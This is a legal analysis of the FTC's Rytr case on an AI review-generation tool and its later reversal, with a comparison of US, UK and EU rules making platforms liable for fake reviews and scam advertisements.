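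To get a review, a user picked a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed in a few keywords, set a level of creativity and asked for up to three versions. The software's reviews could include details the user had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review written as a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and a few words about calling for an inspection, and got a review written as "a roofer by trade" who had used the company for over two years.

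The FTC also had Rytr's usage records. By its count, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. One subscriber produced over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of about one every 70 seconds. Someone who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. If the larger groups include the heavier users, these figures imply at least 480,000 reviews from 630 accounts.

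Some of those were alternative versions of the same text, and the complaint does not give the period over which most subscribers generated them. A subscriber who generated 100 drafts over three years might be an honest enthusiast, but it is much harder to think of an honest reason to generate 39,200 reviews of imitation handbags in a month.

### The two charges and the ban

The FTC charged, by a 3–2 vote, that Rytr had given its subscribers the means and instrumentalities to deceive shoppers, and separately that offering the service was an unfair practice. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* contrasts that vote with the 5–0 vote for the Consumer Review Rule a month earlier. The commissioners agreed that fake reviews were illegal but disagreed about whether a company in Rytr's position was liable for them.

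Rytr settled at once, without payment, on the terms set out in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). For 20 years Rytr could not advertise or sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose. It also had to keep records and report on its compliance. Rytr could still sell a general writing assistant, even one that would write a review on request. The company had already withdrawn the review feature when the FTC announced the case. The FTC made the order final in December 2024, again by a 3–2 vote.

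The majority's best argument was that Rytr's feature invented details. Software given only the words "dog shampoo" has no information about whether a particular dog is shedding less, so anything it writes on the subject will be true only by luck. The majority concluded that such a review would almost certainly be false for a user who copied it and posted it online. Unlike a word processor, which adds no facts of its own, Rytr's feature could lead users to post a false review without making up the lie themselves, just by being too lazy to correct it.

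The argument depends on people having posted the drafts without correcting them. That assumption may be unfair to a customer who wanted help with one review, but it seems reasonable for the subscriber with the handbags, who could hardly have checked a draft every 70 seconds.

### The case for Rytr

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the majority would make a company liable because somebody might misuse its product. He argued that people can also use pencils, paper, printers, word processors and billboards to produce a false advertisement, yet nobody thinks their makers break Section 5. He pointed out that the complaint did not identify any published Rytr review, let alone one that had misled a shopper.

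Ferguson found support in copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for customers who copied television programmes illegally, because the machine also had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it allowed liability for companies that had distributed file-sharing software to promote illegal copying. Ferguson concluded that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC had accepted a similar limit that year when it proposed a clause on suppliers for its rule against impersonation.

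The dissent also raised a free speech objection, since the tool helps people write, and warned against regulating a young industry that nobody yet understood. These objections have less force against a ban on one feature than against a general ban on AI writing tools, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, answered the point about invented details by arguing that a draft can be useful even when it is wrong. A dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that the dog has been shedding more, and correct the review. Holyoak argued that Rytr would hardly have offered three versions to compare if it had expected people to post them blindly. Users also chose the tone and decided whether to publish. If somebody who had never bought the shampoo posted the review, the central lie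 would be the user's claim to be a customer.

The pencil comparison is a good argument against a rule that punishes the maker of every tool somebody could misuse. It fits Rytr's feature less well because Rytr offered it specifically for testimonials, the software supplied the false details, and Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, had records of how many reviews each subscriber generated. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials* offers a closer comparison, suggesting that a writing assistant is in itself no more an instrument of deception than a good editor. But a good editor would not invent facts about an author, such as a job as a roofer.

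The dissenters had a stronger argument about evidence. The complaint alleged that the review feature had "no or de minimis" (almost no) legitimate use. Ferguson wrote that this could have been a reason to support the case if it were true. The FTC offered little evidence that it was, and an honest customer could plainly use the feature to draft an honest review.

### Why the FTC set the order aside

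Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to modify or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the agency's first action under that instruction.

The vote on December 22, 2025 was 2–0. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order.

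The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests mainly on legal grounds. Ferguson and Meador found that the complaint had failed to allege a violation of Section 5, and that the ban therefore protected no one and burdened innovation for no purpose. They listed three situations in which courts and the FTC had accepted the means and instrumentalities theory, and found that Rytr fit none of them.

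### The older cases behind the doctrine

The doctrine began with *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which an underwear manufacturer had labelled its goods as wool when they were not. The manufacturer argued that the shops it supplied knew the truth. The Supreme Court held that it was still responsible, because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers. Without such a rule, a company could avoid Section 5 by always lying through somebody else.

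The 2025 order cites *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* on supplying deceptive marketing material. Judge Kalodner (1963) recounts that Regina gave retailers of its floor polishers and vacuum cleaners "suggested list prices" that it knew few shops charged. Retailers printed the list price beside their own lower one, which made an ordinary price look like a bargain. The court upheld the FTC's order against Regina, including for advertisements that Regina had not helped to pay for. The FTC did not have to prove that Regina intended to deceive anyone; the possibility of deception was enough. But its order against Regina covered only list prices that the company knew, or had reason to know, were above what shops usually charged.

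Commissioners later disagreed about how far this reasoning extends when the customer writes its own advertisement. Shell sold a fuel ingredient to Castrol and another company, along with promotional material about a test in which treated petrol improved a car's acceleration by 32 feet after the engine had run on it for 5,000 miles. Both customers put the 32-foot claim on the packaging of their products, although many such products were meant for a single tank. *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000) held that a supplier is liable if it passes on a misleading claim with "knowledge or reason to expect" that consumers may be deceived.

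Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, replied that a supplier is liable under this doctrine only for its own misrepresentations, even if somebody else delivers them. Shell had told its customers to make their own assessment, and they had paid for separate tests that showed no significant gain. On this view, Shell had at most assisted somebody else's deception, and Swindle doubted that the FTC could bring cases for assistance alone. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1994 that private plaintiffs could not sue for aiding and abetting under the main ban on securities fraud, and the same reasoning might apply to Section 5. Ferguson admits in his Rytr dissent that courts have described the doctrine both ways. If Swindle was right, it would be much harder to hold a tool provider liable, because the FTC would have to treat the fake review as the provider's own statement.

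In discussing the supply of inherently deceptive products, the 2025 order cites *Gellman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961), a case about punchboards. Punchboards had many small holes, each hiding a numbered ticket. A shop's customer paid to punch one out and won goods if the number was lucky. Gellman Brothers, a Minneapolis wholesaler, advertised 19 types of punchboard in its catalogue but said it did not know that buyers would use them to sell merchandise. Judge Vogel did not believe this, since the catalogue called some of them merchandise boards, and added that whether the sellers knew was "without significance".

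*Gellman* is an odd authority for the point because the charge did not require anyone to be deceived. The FTC had charged the wholesaler with an unfair practice, on the ground that selling goods by lottery was against public policy. The case is also awkward for Ferguson and Meador. A year earlier, in *Peerless Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Hastings (1960) had upheld an order against a company that sold mostly blank boards. Buyers added the prizes themselves and could have used the boards for cash games, which the FTC conceded it had no authority to regulate. The court rejected this possible other use as a defence because the boards were "designed and used primarily" for selling merchandise by lottery.

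The D.C. Circuit set a limit in *U.S. Printing & Novelty Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953). The FTC had banned a printer from selling boards "suitable for use" in such lotteries, and the court narrowed the ban to boards "designed or intended" for that use. The FTC could therefore ban a product built for unlawful use even if it had other uses, but could not ban a product merely because a buyer could use it unlawfully.

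**Supplying someone who will deceive.** In the third case, the original Waltham company, founded in Massachusetts in 1849, had stopped making clocks, and a new company had bought its name. The new company licensed the name to David Singer for a royalty of fifty cents per clock. Singer sold clocks imported from West Germany and advertised for distributors by promising them the backing of a "famous 150-year-old company". Judge Duffy (1963) records in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* that many people misled in this way paid for the right to sell the clocks.

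Waltham pointed to a clause that required its approval for all advertising. But Singer's wife testified that they had mailed proposed advertisements to Waltham and run them when they heard nothing back. Waltham's officers also received many complaints but did nothing until more than two months after the FTC filed its case. The court held Waltham responsible for the deception.

*Waltham* is the most useful precedent for AI tools because it concerned an ordinary product, a licence to use a trade name. Ferguson read the case as requiring proof of knowledge. The court relied on what the company knew, but it stated the legal rule without mentioning knowledge, and *Gellman* had treated knowledge as irrelevant. One way to reconcile the two decisions is to hold a company that sells an ordinary product liable only once it knows, or ought to know, what its customer is doing with it. If the product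 was designed for unlawful use, the company would be liable without further proof.

### Which defects a fuller complaint could cure

Most of the defects Ferguson and Meador identified in the means and instrumentalities charge were a lack of evidence that the FTC might have been able to find. They also raised two legal points that more evidence would not fully resolve.

| Objection in the 2025 order | What could answer it |
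|---|---|
| The FTC did not allege that anyone had published a review | Reviews on shopping sites that match Rytr's output |
| It did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, of the misuse | Complaints to Rytr, or proof that staff had looked at the heaviest users' output |
| It did not support its claim about the lack of legitimate use | A sample of sessions, showing how many users were real customers |
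| Rytr did not itself create deceptive marketing material | A ruling that text from Rytr's software counts as material from Rytr |
| A product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive | Nothing, unless a court prefers the test of primary use in *Peerless* |

The lack of a published review was the most damaging gap, because a draft that nobody posts cannot mislead a shopper. It was also perhaps the easiest gap to fill. The FTC could have searched for published reviews using the exact text of at least some outputs and the names of garage door companies in a dozen or so cities, for which one subscriber had generated hundreds of reviews. *Gellman* and *Regina* suggest that the FTC does not need proof of actual harm, but in both cases the products had at least reached the public.

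Knowledge would have been harder to prove, because Rytr's records show that the company held the figures but not that anyone had looked at them. Still, a fuller complaint could have argued that a company with 24 customers who had each generated over 10,000 reviews had reason to ask what they were doing. Rytr would have replied that it withdrew the feature before the FTC announced its case, whereas Waltham kept its licence in place for months after learning of the fraud.

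Ferguson and Meador's most important statement for other companies is that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate, pro-consumer use. Taken literally, this protects almost any writing tool from that charge, and it is more generous to suppliers than *Peerless* was. They also said that the complaint acknowledged such uses, including an editable first draft of a review. But the paragraph they cite alleges only that the software produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. The complaint does list harmless uses for the rest of the service, such as emails and story plots. Whether Rytr had a legitimate product therefore depends partly on whether one considers the whole subscription or only the review feature.

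But the 2025 order does not protect every tool that has a lawful use. Ferguson and Meador accepted that a supplier is liable if it has actual or constructive knowledge that a customer will use its product to deceive, and they did not limit this to products with no honest purpose. In the supplement example, the writing tool's maker would probably not be liable if it sold a general assistant and never learned about the 500 reviews. If the supplement company had told its account manager that it wanted 500 reviews from invented customers, the maker would be in much the same position as Waltham.

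### The unfairness charge

The unfairness charge avoided some of these problems. The FTC did not need to decide whether Rytr had made a statement to anyone, and the statutory test does not mention knowledge. The hard part was proving the injury and weighing it against the benefits.

The majority argued that unlimited reviews would "pollute the marketplace", that shoppers could not tell them from real ones, and that honest businesses would lose sales to businesses that cheated. Holyoak called this speculation because the FTC had not shown that even one false review had reached a shopper. The FTC agreed in its 2025 order. This again looks like a failure of evidence. The statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury, so the FTC does not have to wait for losses. But it needs some reason to think the drafts were posted online. A few examples of published reviews, together with the volume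 of drafts shown in Rytr's records, might well have been enough.

Weighing the benefits is harder. Holyoak argued that the feature saved time and led some customers to write reviews they would never have written otherwise, which helps shoppers and honest sellers. Unlimited plans were also useful to people who wanted emails and articles. The majority assumed the point in dispute when it replied that there were "no legitimate benefits" from a service generating unlimited false reviews.

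The FTC could have made a better argument by comparing Rytr's design with a safer one. Rytr could have asked users what had happened, told the software not to add facts, and limited each account to, say, 50 reviews a month. A real customer would have lost very little, and people using the tool to write emails would have been unaffected. Rytr's actual design would then have to be justified by the added benefit of unlimited reviews with invented details, which seems close to nothing. The FTC's complaint mentioned that Rytr set no limit on reviews for unlimited subscribers, but did not develop the point.

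The punchboard cases would not help much here, although they were unfairness cases. The courts in them relied on a public policy against lotteries, and public policy can no longer be the main basis for an unfairness finding.

When the case was new, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* treated both charges as an expansion of the law. That seems right, particularly for unfairness. Without a knowledge requirement, a supplier could break the law through a design it honestly believed was useful. The usual result would only be an order to stop, but a 20-year ban is serious for a small company.

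### What the reversal does and does not bind

The 2024 settlement bound only Rytr, so the immediate effect of cancelling it was that Rytr may sell a review generator again without breaching an order. The cancellation does not give other companies immunity, and the FTC said it would continue to act against companies that use AI to break the law. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that about half an hour after announcing the reversal, the agency announced its warning letters to ten businesses about fake reviews.

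Reed Smith expects defence lawyers to argue that their clients fall outside the three situations. FTC staff will struggle to pursue a case like Rytr under the present leadership. In the *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the decision "a green light for scammers". This is an overstatement, because a business that posts the fakes is as liable as before. But the tool provider has less reason to check what its customers are doing.

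A later Commission could take the opposite view. Ferguson and Meador relied on the agency's broad discretion over what is in the public interest, and their successors will have it too. To restore the ban on Rytr, those successors would probably have to bring a new case or get the company to agree. They could also charge another tool provider, though that company would certainly cite the 2025 order in its defence and might argue that the FTC had led it to believe its product was lawful.

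The order does not bind courts, and two commissioners cannot overrule *Regina*, *Gellman*, *Peerless* and *Waltham*, which are federal appeals court decisions. A judge could find the 2025 reasoning persuasive, or decide that it demands too much where a product is designed mainly for deception. The order also deals only with Section 5, so it does not settle whether a company that sells software for generating fake reviews "creates" or "sells" them under the Consumer Review Rule, which was not yet in force when the FTC brought its case.

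A state attorney general could still bring a case like Rytr under state law. Courts in many states look to the FTC for guidance in interpreting their own consumer laws, so the FTC's reversal would help the defendant but not decide the case. The law firm Alston & Bird discusses the reversal alongside an executive order of December 11, 2025 that seeks a national AI policy and aims to override some state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state's general ban on deceptive practices, and New York did not need an AI law in 2013 to act against companies that wrote fake reviews for others.

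## Holding the platform responsible

The marketplace did not write the 500 sleep-aid reviews, but it can see that the accounts behind them all opened in the same week, and it can delete them all in an afternoon. It also earns a commission on every bottle and, unlike a small overseas trader, will not disappear when a regulator investigates. American law nevertheless does not hold most platforms liable for displaying other people's fake reviews. British law has required platforms to act against such reviews since April 2025, and EU law is stricter than American law but less strict than British law.

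### How Section 230 protects a review site

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to a 1995 New York court ruling. A user of Prodigy, an early online service, had posted a message accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court held that Stratton Oakmont could sue Prodigy as the publisher of the message because Prodigy moderated its boards. A rival service that did not moderate had won a similar case, so the safest policy for a website was not to moderate at all.

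Section 230 removed that incentive. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A shopper who sued the marketplace for displaying the 500 reviews would almost certainly lose, because the supplement company provided them.

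Telling the marketplace about the fraud would not change this. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted hoax advertisements for offensive T-shirts and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran complained repeatedly and the posts kept appearing, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 still protected AOL. The judges reasoned that if a complaint created liability, services would delete anything that anyone complained about. A restaurant, for example, could get a bad review removed by calling it fake.

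Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, among others, but none for the FTC. In 2022 a federal court in Texas dismissed part of the agency's case against Match Group, which runs the dating site Match.com. The FTC alleged that Match emailed non-subscribers that somebody was interested in them, even though it had already flagged some of the interested accounts as likely frauds, and that people paid to subscribe as a result. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims based on those emails. States cannot avoid this bar by using their own consumer laws either, because Section 230 overrides any state law inconsistent with it.

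A platform loses the protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the deceptive material. LeadClick, an advertising network, recruited marketers to promote weight-loss products. Some built fake news sites with invented reporters and comments from invented readers praising the products. LeadClick knew about the sites, paid the marketers and sometimes told them what to change. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court held that LeadClick had helped develop the content and was also liable for its own deceptive conduct.

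Section 230 also doesn't cover what a platform says about its reviews. In November 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Sitejabber, a review site that had collected ratings from online shoppers at the time of purchase, before they had received anything. Sitejabber presented these as ratings from people who had experienced the product. The shoppers were real and may have rated the checkout page honestly, but Sitejabber itself made the claim that they had experienced the product.

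### What the Consumer Review Rule leaves out

The FTC did not try to get around Section 230 when it wrote the Consumer Review Rule. The rule's main ban applies to a business that writes, creates or sells a fake review, and a marketplace does none of these by displaying one. The provisions on buying reviews and on getting them from insiders also expressly exempt "consumer review hosting", which means providing the technical means for people to see reviews that consumers have submitted. A platform can still break the rule through its own conduct, for example by hiding negative reviews while claiming to show them all.

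The FTC has no rule that requires a marketplace to look for fake reviews or to remove those it finds. The FTC could argue under Section 5 that ignoring obvious fraud is an unfair practice, but the marketplace would invoke Section 230 and probably win. Many platforms remove fakes anyway, because shoppers stop using a site they don't trust. That incentive is weaker when fake reviews increase sales and shoppers cannot spot them.

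### Reviews summarised by the platform's own AI

The marketplace's AI summary is a harder case, because the marketplace's own software generates the text the shopper reads. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether Section 230 covers generated text. The answer may matter a good deal, since Amazon has shown AI-written summaries of customer reviews since 2023.

The marketplace's best precedent is *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016). A locksmith, Douglas Kimzey, complained that Yelp had turned a hostile review into its own content by adding a star rating. The appeals court disagreed, because Yelp had only averaged users' ratings. The marketplace could argue that its software does the same with words. It could also argue that summarizing content is a way of digesting it, and the statute's definitions include companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

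But that definition only identifies who may claim the protection. Whoever claims it must still show that somebody else provided the information, and calculating an average is much more mechanical than generating a paragraph. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated material "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside the protection. The Court decided the case on other grounds. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

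The result may depend on how the software words the summary. Consider three versions:

- "Many customers report falling asleep faster."
- "This supplement helps you fall asleep faster."
- "This supplement is clinically proven to help you fall asleep faster."

If every fake review mentions falling asleep faster, the first sentence accurately reports what they claim, and the marketplace has a fair argument under *Kimzey*. The second makes a health claim under the marketplace's own heading without attributing it to customers. In the third, if no reviewer mentioned a clinical trial, the software has invented a fact, and it is hard to see who else could have provided it. A marketplace could reduce its risk considerably by instructing the software to attribute every claim, but shoppers who read the first sentence would be just as likely to buy the pills.

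The Consumer Review Rule fits the summary badly. The summary is not a review, because no purported customer submitted it. It might be a testimonial, which the rule defines as a promotional message that people are likely to take as reflecting a consumer's experience. The marketplace would then have created a testimonial from customers who do not exist, and section 465.2(a) does not require knowledge. That reading seems strained for a paragraph condensing hundreds of opinions, and the FTC would have an easier time with an ordinary deception charge under Section 5.

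### The UK duty to take reasonable steps

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 starts from the opposite position. Schedule 20 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so the regulator does not have to show that a particular shopper would have bought something else. Paragraph 13 deals with reviews. It defines a fake review as one that purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not, and it bans four things:

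- submitting a fake review, or one that conceals an incentive, or commissioning somebody else to do so;
- publishing reviews in a misleading way, for example by leaving out the negative ones;
- publishing reviews without taking "such reasonable and proportionate steps as are necessary" to prevent and remove fakes;
- offering traders a service that carries out or facilitates these practices.

The third ban applies to the marketplace and requires it to make an effort. A marketplace that ran no checks would be liable even if it had never heard of the supplement company, but one that ran sensible checks and was still fooled would not. In its guidance, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, expects publishers to have a clear policy against fakes, assess how likely they are to appear, and detect, investigate and remove them. A shop with a few dozen reviews need not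 do as much as an international marketplace.

The Act also avoids much of the American argument about AI summaries. The duty covers both reviews and "consumer review information", which the Act defines as information derived from or influenced by reviews. A star rating plainly qualifies, and so does a paragraph that software generates from reviews. The CMA would ask what the marketplace did to keep false material out of the summary, and would not need to decide who the summary's author was.

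The ban on facilitation could apply to some tool providers. A broker who recruits reviewers in a private chat group is an obvious target. The provider of a general writing assistant is probably not a target, but the provider of a dedicated review generator like Rytr's would face more legal risk in Britain than under the FTC's 2025 reasoning. It could still argue that its service helped people write honest reviews.

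The CMA can fine a company for any of these breaches, up to £300,000 or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A marketplace with a turnover of £1 billion would face a maximum fine of £100 million, and could appeal to a court.

### Google, Amazon and the first investigations

The CMA's best-known results on reviews came from cases it began under the previous law. It opened formal investigations into Google and Amazon in June 2021 because it was concerned that neither was doing enough to detect fake reviews or punish the businesses that benefited from them. Both eventually gave undertakings, which are binding promises that settle a case without a finding that the company broke the law.

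In its January 2025 undertakings, Google agreed to improve its detection of fake reviews, put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses caught using them, and switch off new reviews for those businesses. Businesses that reoffend lose all their reviews for at least six months. Google also agreed to ban people who repeatedly post fake reviews of UK businesses, wherever they live, and to report to the CMA for three years.

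Amazon followed in June 2025, promising to sanction sellers and reviewers, including by banning them from the site. Its undertakings also deal with "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches a successful product's reviews to a different product, so that headphones might appear with hundreds of good reviews for a phone charger. The FTC had left a ban on this practice out of its own rule.

These undertakings make the platform punish the seller. A warning on a plumber's profile probably hurts the plumber's business more than a letter from a regulator would, and Google can impose it without a lawsuit. But a company now decides whether the plumber cheated, and if its software is wrong, the plumber may lose customers before anyone looks at an appeal. The undertakings are also negotiated settlements, so they are weak precedent, like an FTC consent order.

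The new duty took effect on April 6, 2025, and the CMA said it would spend the first three months helping businesses comply. It then checked the websites of more than a hundred review publishers and wrote to dozens that did not seem to be doing enough. In March 2026 it opened investigations into five companies, including the car marketplace Autotrader, the review company Feefo and the delivery service Just Eat. The Autotrader and Feefo investigations concern whether one-star reviews were missing from dealers' ratings, and the Just Eat investigation concerns whether the company's system inflated some ratings. These cases are at least as much about how platforms handle real opinions as about whether they let in false ones. Opening an investigation does not mean the CMA has found a breach, and the phrase "reasonable and proportionate" will remain vague until the CMA or a court applies it in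 a contested case.

### EU rules on reviews and hosting

The European Union amended its directive on unfair commercial practices in 2019, and member states have applied the changes since May 2022. The amended directive requires a business that gives consumers access to reviews to tell them whether it checks that the reviews come from people who bought or used the product, and if so how. A marketplace can comply by saying that it does not check. The rule relies on shoppers to notice that statement and discount the reviews, and most shoppers probably won't read it.

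The amended directive also bans two practices outright. A business may not describe reviews as coming from real customers unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check, and nobody may submit or commission false reviews to promote a product. The first ban resembles the UK duty but applies only to platforms that say their reviews come from real customers.

Shortly before the rules took effect, the European Commission and national authorities examined 223 large websites. They could not confirm that 144 of the sites were doing enough to ensure reviews were authentic, and 104 did not tell visitors how they collected and processed reviews. Because of the timing, these findings are better evidence of the need for the rules than of how well they have worked.

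A separate law, the Digital Services Act, sets out when a platform is liable for what its users post. A hosting service is exempt from liability for illegal content it does not know about, provided it removes the content promptly on finding out. Users can report content, and a sufficiently clear report counts as knowledge, so Zeran would have had a much better case in Europe. Member states cannot impose a general duty to monitor content. On these facts, the marketplace would be exempt until somebody sent it convincing evidence about the 500 reviews, and would then have to act quickly to stay exempt.

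The exemption covers only information that users supply, so it probably doesn't extend to a summary the marketplace generates. A platform may also lose the exemption if it takes an active role. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace is not neutral when it promotes particular offers or optimises their presentation, and so cannot rely on the hosting exemption for those offers. The court was applying an older law with almost the same wording.

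The marketplace in the supplement example therefore faces different risks in each place.

| What the marketplace does | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays fakes it does not know about | Section 230 protects it | Liable if it did not take reasonable steps | Exempt as a host, but must disclose whether and how it checks reviews |
| Leaves them up after a convincing report | Section 230 still protects it | Probably liable | Loses the hosting exemption |
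| Calls reviews genuine without checking | Liable for its own claim | Liable | Liable |
| Repeats the fakes in an AI summary | Unsettled | The same duty as for reviews | Hosting exemption probably unavailable |
| Maximum fine | Normally none for a first breach of Section 5; $53,088 per violation of an FTC rule | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act; national limits for unfair practices |

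### The Impersonation Rule and the notice of September 2026

The FTC is now considering a partial move towards the European position, though for scam advertisements and not for reviews. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), usually called the Impersonation Rule, bans people from posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming its endorsement. The agency began work on the rule in December 2021, published a draft in October 2022 and held a hearing in May 2023. According to the FTC, the commissioners approved the final version 3–0, and it took effect on April 1, 2024. Such impersonation was already illegal, but according to FTC guidance, the rule allowed the agency to seek civil penalties and refunds for consumers.

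The FTC (2024) published the final rule and proposed extending it on the same day. Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024* (2024) summarises the two main changes: a ban on impersonating individuals, and liability for those who supply goods or services knowing a customer will use them for impersonation. The second was a version of the means and instrumentalities doctrine that required knowledge, and could have applied to a company that sold voice-cloning software or hosted a fake bank's website. The rule in force still covers only the impersonators.

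The FTC (2026) returned to the subject on September 24, 2026, with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for views before the agency has drafted a rule. The notice, published in the Federal Register on October 1 as document 2026-20143, concerns ad optimisation, the service by which a platform decides who sees an advertisement. An advertiser typically chooses a goal, such as sales, and the platform's software predicts which users are most likely to respond and shows them the advertisement. Software that is good at finding buyers for running shoes may be equally good at finding people who will believe a message falsely claiming to be from the tax office.

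The FTC complains that platforms profit from this service "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). The agency is asking whether search engines, social media companies and marketplaces should face new requirements. *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that the agency may take other action instead of changing its impersonation rule.

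The FTC published this notice nine months after it cancelled the Rytr order, but the two cases differ in ways that matter to its reasoning. The agency had no evidence that anyone published Rytr's drafts, whereas the platform itself shows a scam advertisement to the public. The platform also chooses the audience and usually earns more when more people respond. Both cases raise the question of what the company knew. A platform may not know that a particular advertisement is a scam, since most advertisers are honest and software approves most advertisements.

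A rule of this kind would not cover the supplement company's reviews, because the invented customers are neither a government nor a business. The reasoning behind it would apply more easily. If the marketplace also sold the company a sponsored place at the top of its search results, it would be charging to promote a product backed by 500 fake reviews.

### The case for making platforms answer for scam advertisements

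Supporters first point to the platform's incentive, since it is paid for the advertisement while the victim bears the loss. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the FTC's view that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, cites FTC data showing that people reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025. The scammer may be abroad and unreachable, so the platform could be the only party that pays a penalty.

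*Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*, by Truth in Advertising, reports that when the group searched Google for "passport application" and "passport renewal" in November 2026, the top sponsored result was Gov+, a private company with no connection to the government. The State Department had also paid for an advertisement, but its site appeared further down. Google's policy is to label such private services "Not a government website", and it had labelled some of the others but not Gov+. When customers complained, Gov+ often replied that it did not control how search engines displayed or labelled its results.

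The missing label is good evidence that Google could do more at little cost, because it had already designed the label. The example also shows how hard the platform's job would be, since Gov+ is a real company and a regulator might need months to decide whether its name and advertising amount to impersonation. Truth in Advertising also found that 120 of the 141 active passport couriers registered with the State Department used deceptive marketing, so a platform that only checked the register would have let all 120 through.

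Private lawsuits make stronger accusations. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* (2025) are financial professionals whose names and faces appeared without their consent in advertisements that faked their endorsement of fraudulent investments. They allege that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approved, amplified and profited from the advertisements. *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) alleges that Meta tracks how much it earns from scam advertisements and has rejected measures that would have reduced them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that figure rough and overly inclusive. If the plaintiffs can prove such allegations, a platform could hardly claim that it had no reason to check its advertisements for fraud.

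EPIC wants the FTC to write rules about how advertising systems work. Platforms would have to verify who is buying ad optimisation, refuse to sell it to confirmed impersonators, give consumers certain information about advertisers, and keep records of the advertisements they sell. Most of these duties apply before anyone judges an advertisement's claims, which makes them cheaper to follow and easier to defend in court. But they would also miss a good deal of deception. Verifying Gov+, for example, would establish who owns it without requiring any change to its advertisement.

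### The case against

The main legal objection is based on Section 230. TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* describes two comments that the technology think tank filed on November 30, 2026, one of them with the support of free speech scholars, civil liberties organisations and trade associations. TechFreedom objects that the FTC treats Section 230 as protecting only "passive" hosting, so that a platform would lose its protection by recommending or promoting what others post. TechFreedom's president, Berin Szóka, replies that Congress wanted platforms to exercise judgement over content, and that selecting material is part of what any publisher does.

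The dispute centres on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about a different law. The Court recognised that a platform may be exercising its own right of free speech when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A few weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit considered a claim by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge". The judges reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not cover it. TechFreedom answers that publishers have always recommended things, and that Section 230 protects platforms precisely when they act as publishers. By its count, every other appeals court to decide the question has rejected the FTC's position.

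TechFreedom seems right that the FTC is relying on the minority view, and an agency cannot change the meaning of a statute by adopting a rule. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But Szóka's prediction that even the largest platforms "would go under" is about liability for recommending ordinary posts. A rule limited to paid advertisements would not cover those posts, and a platform can turn down an advertiser without silencing its users. A court might still find it hard to accept the FTC's theory for advertisements and reject it for everything else.

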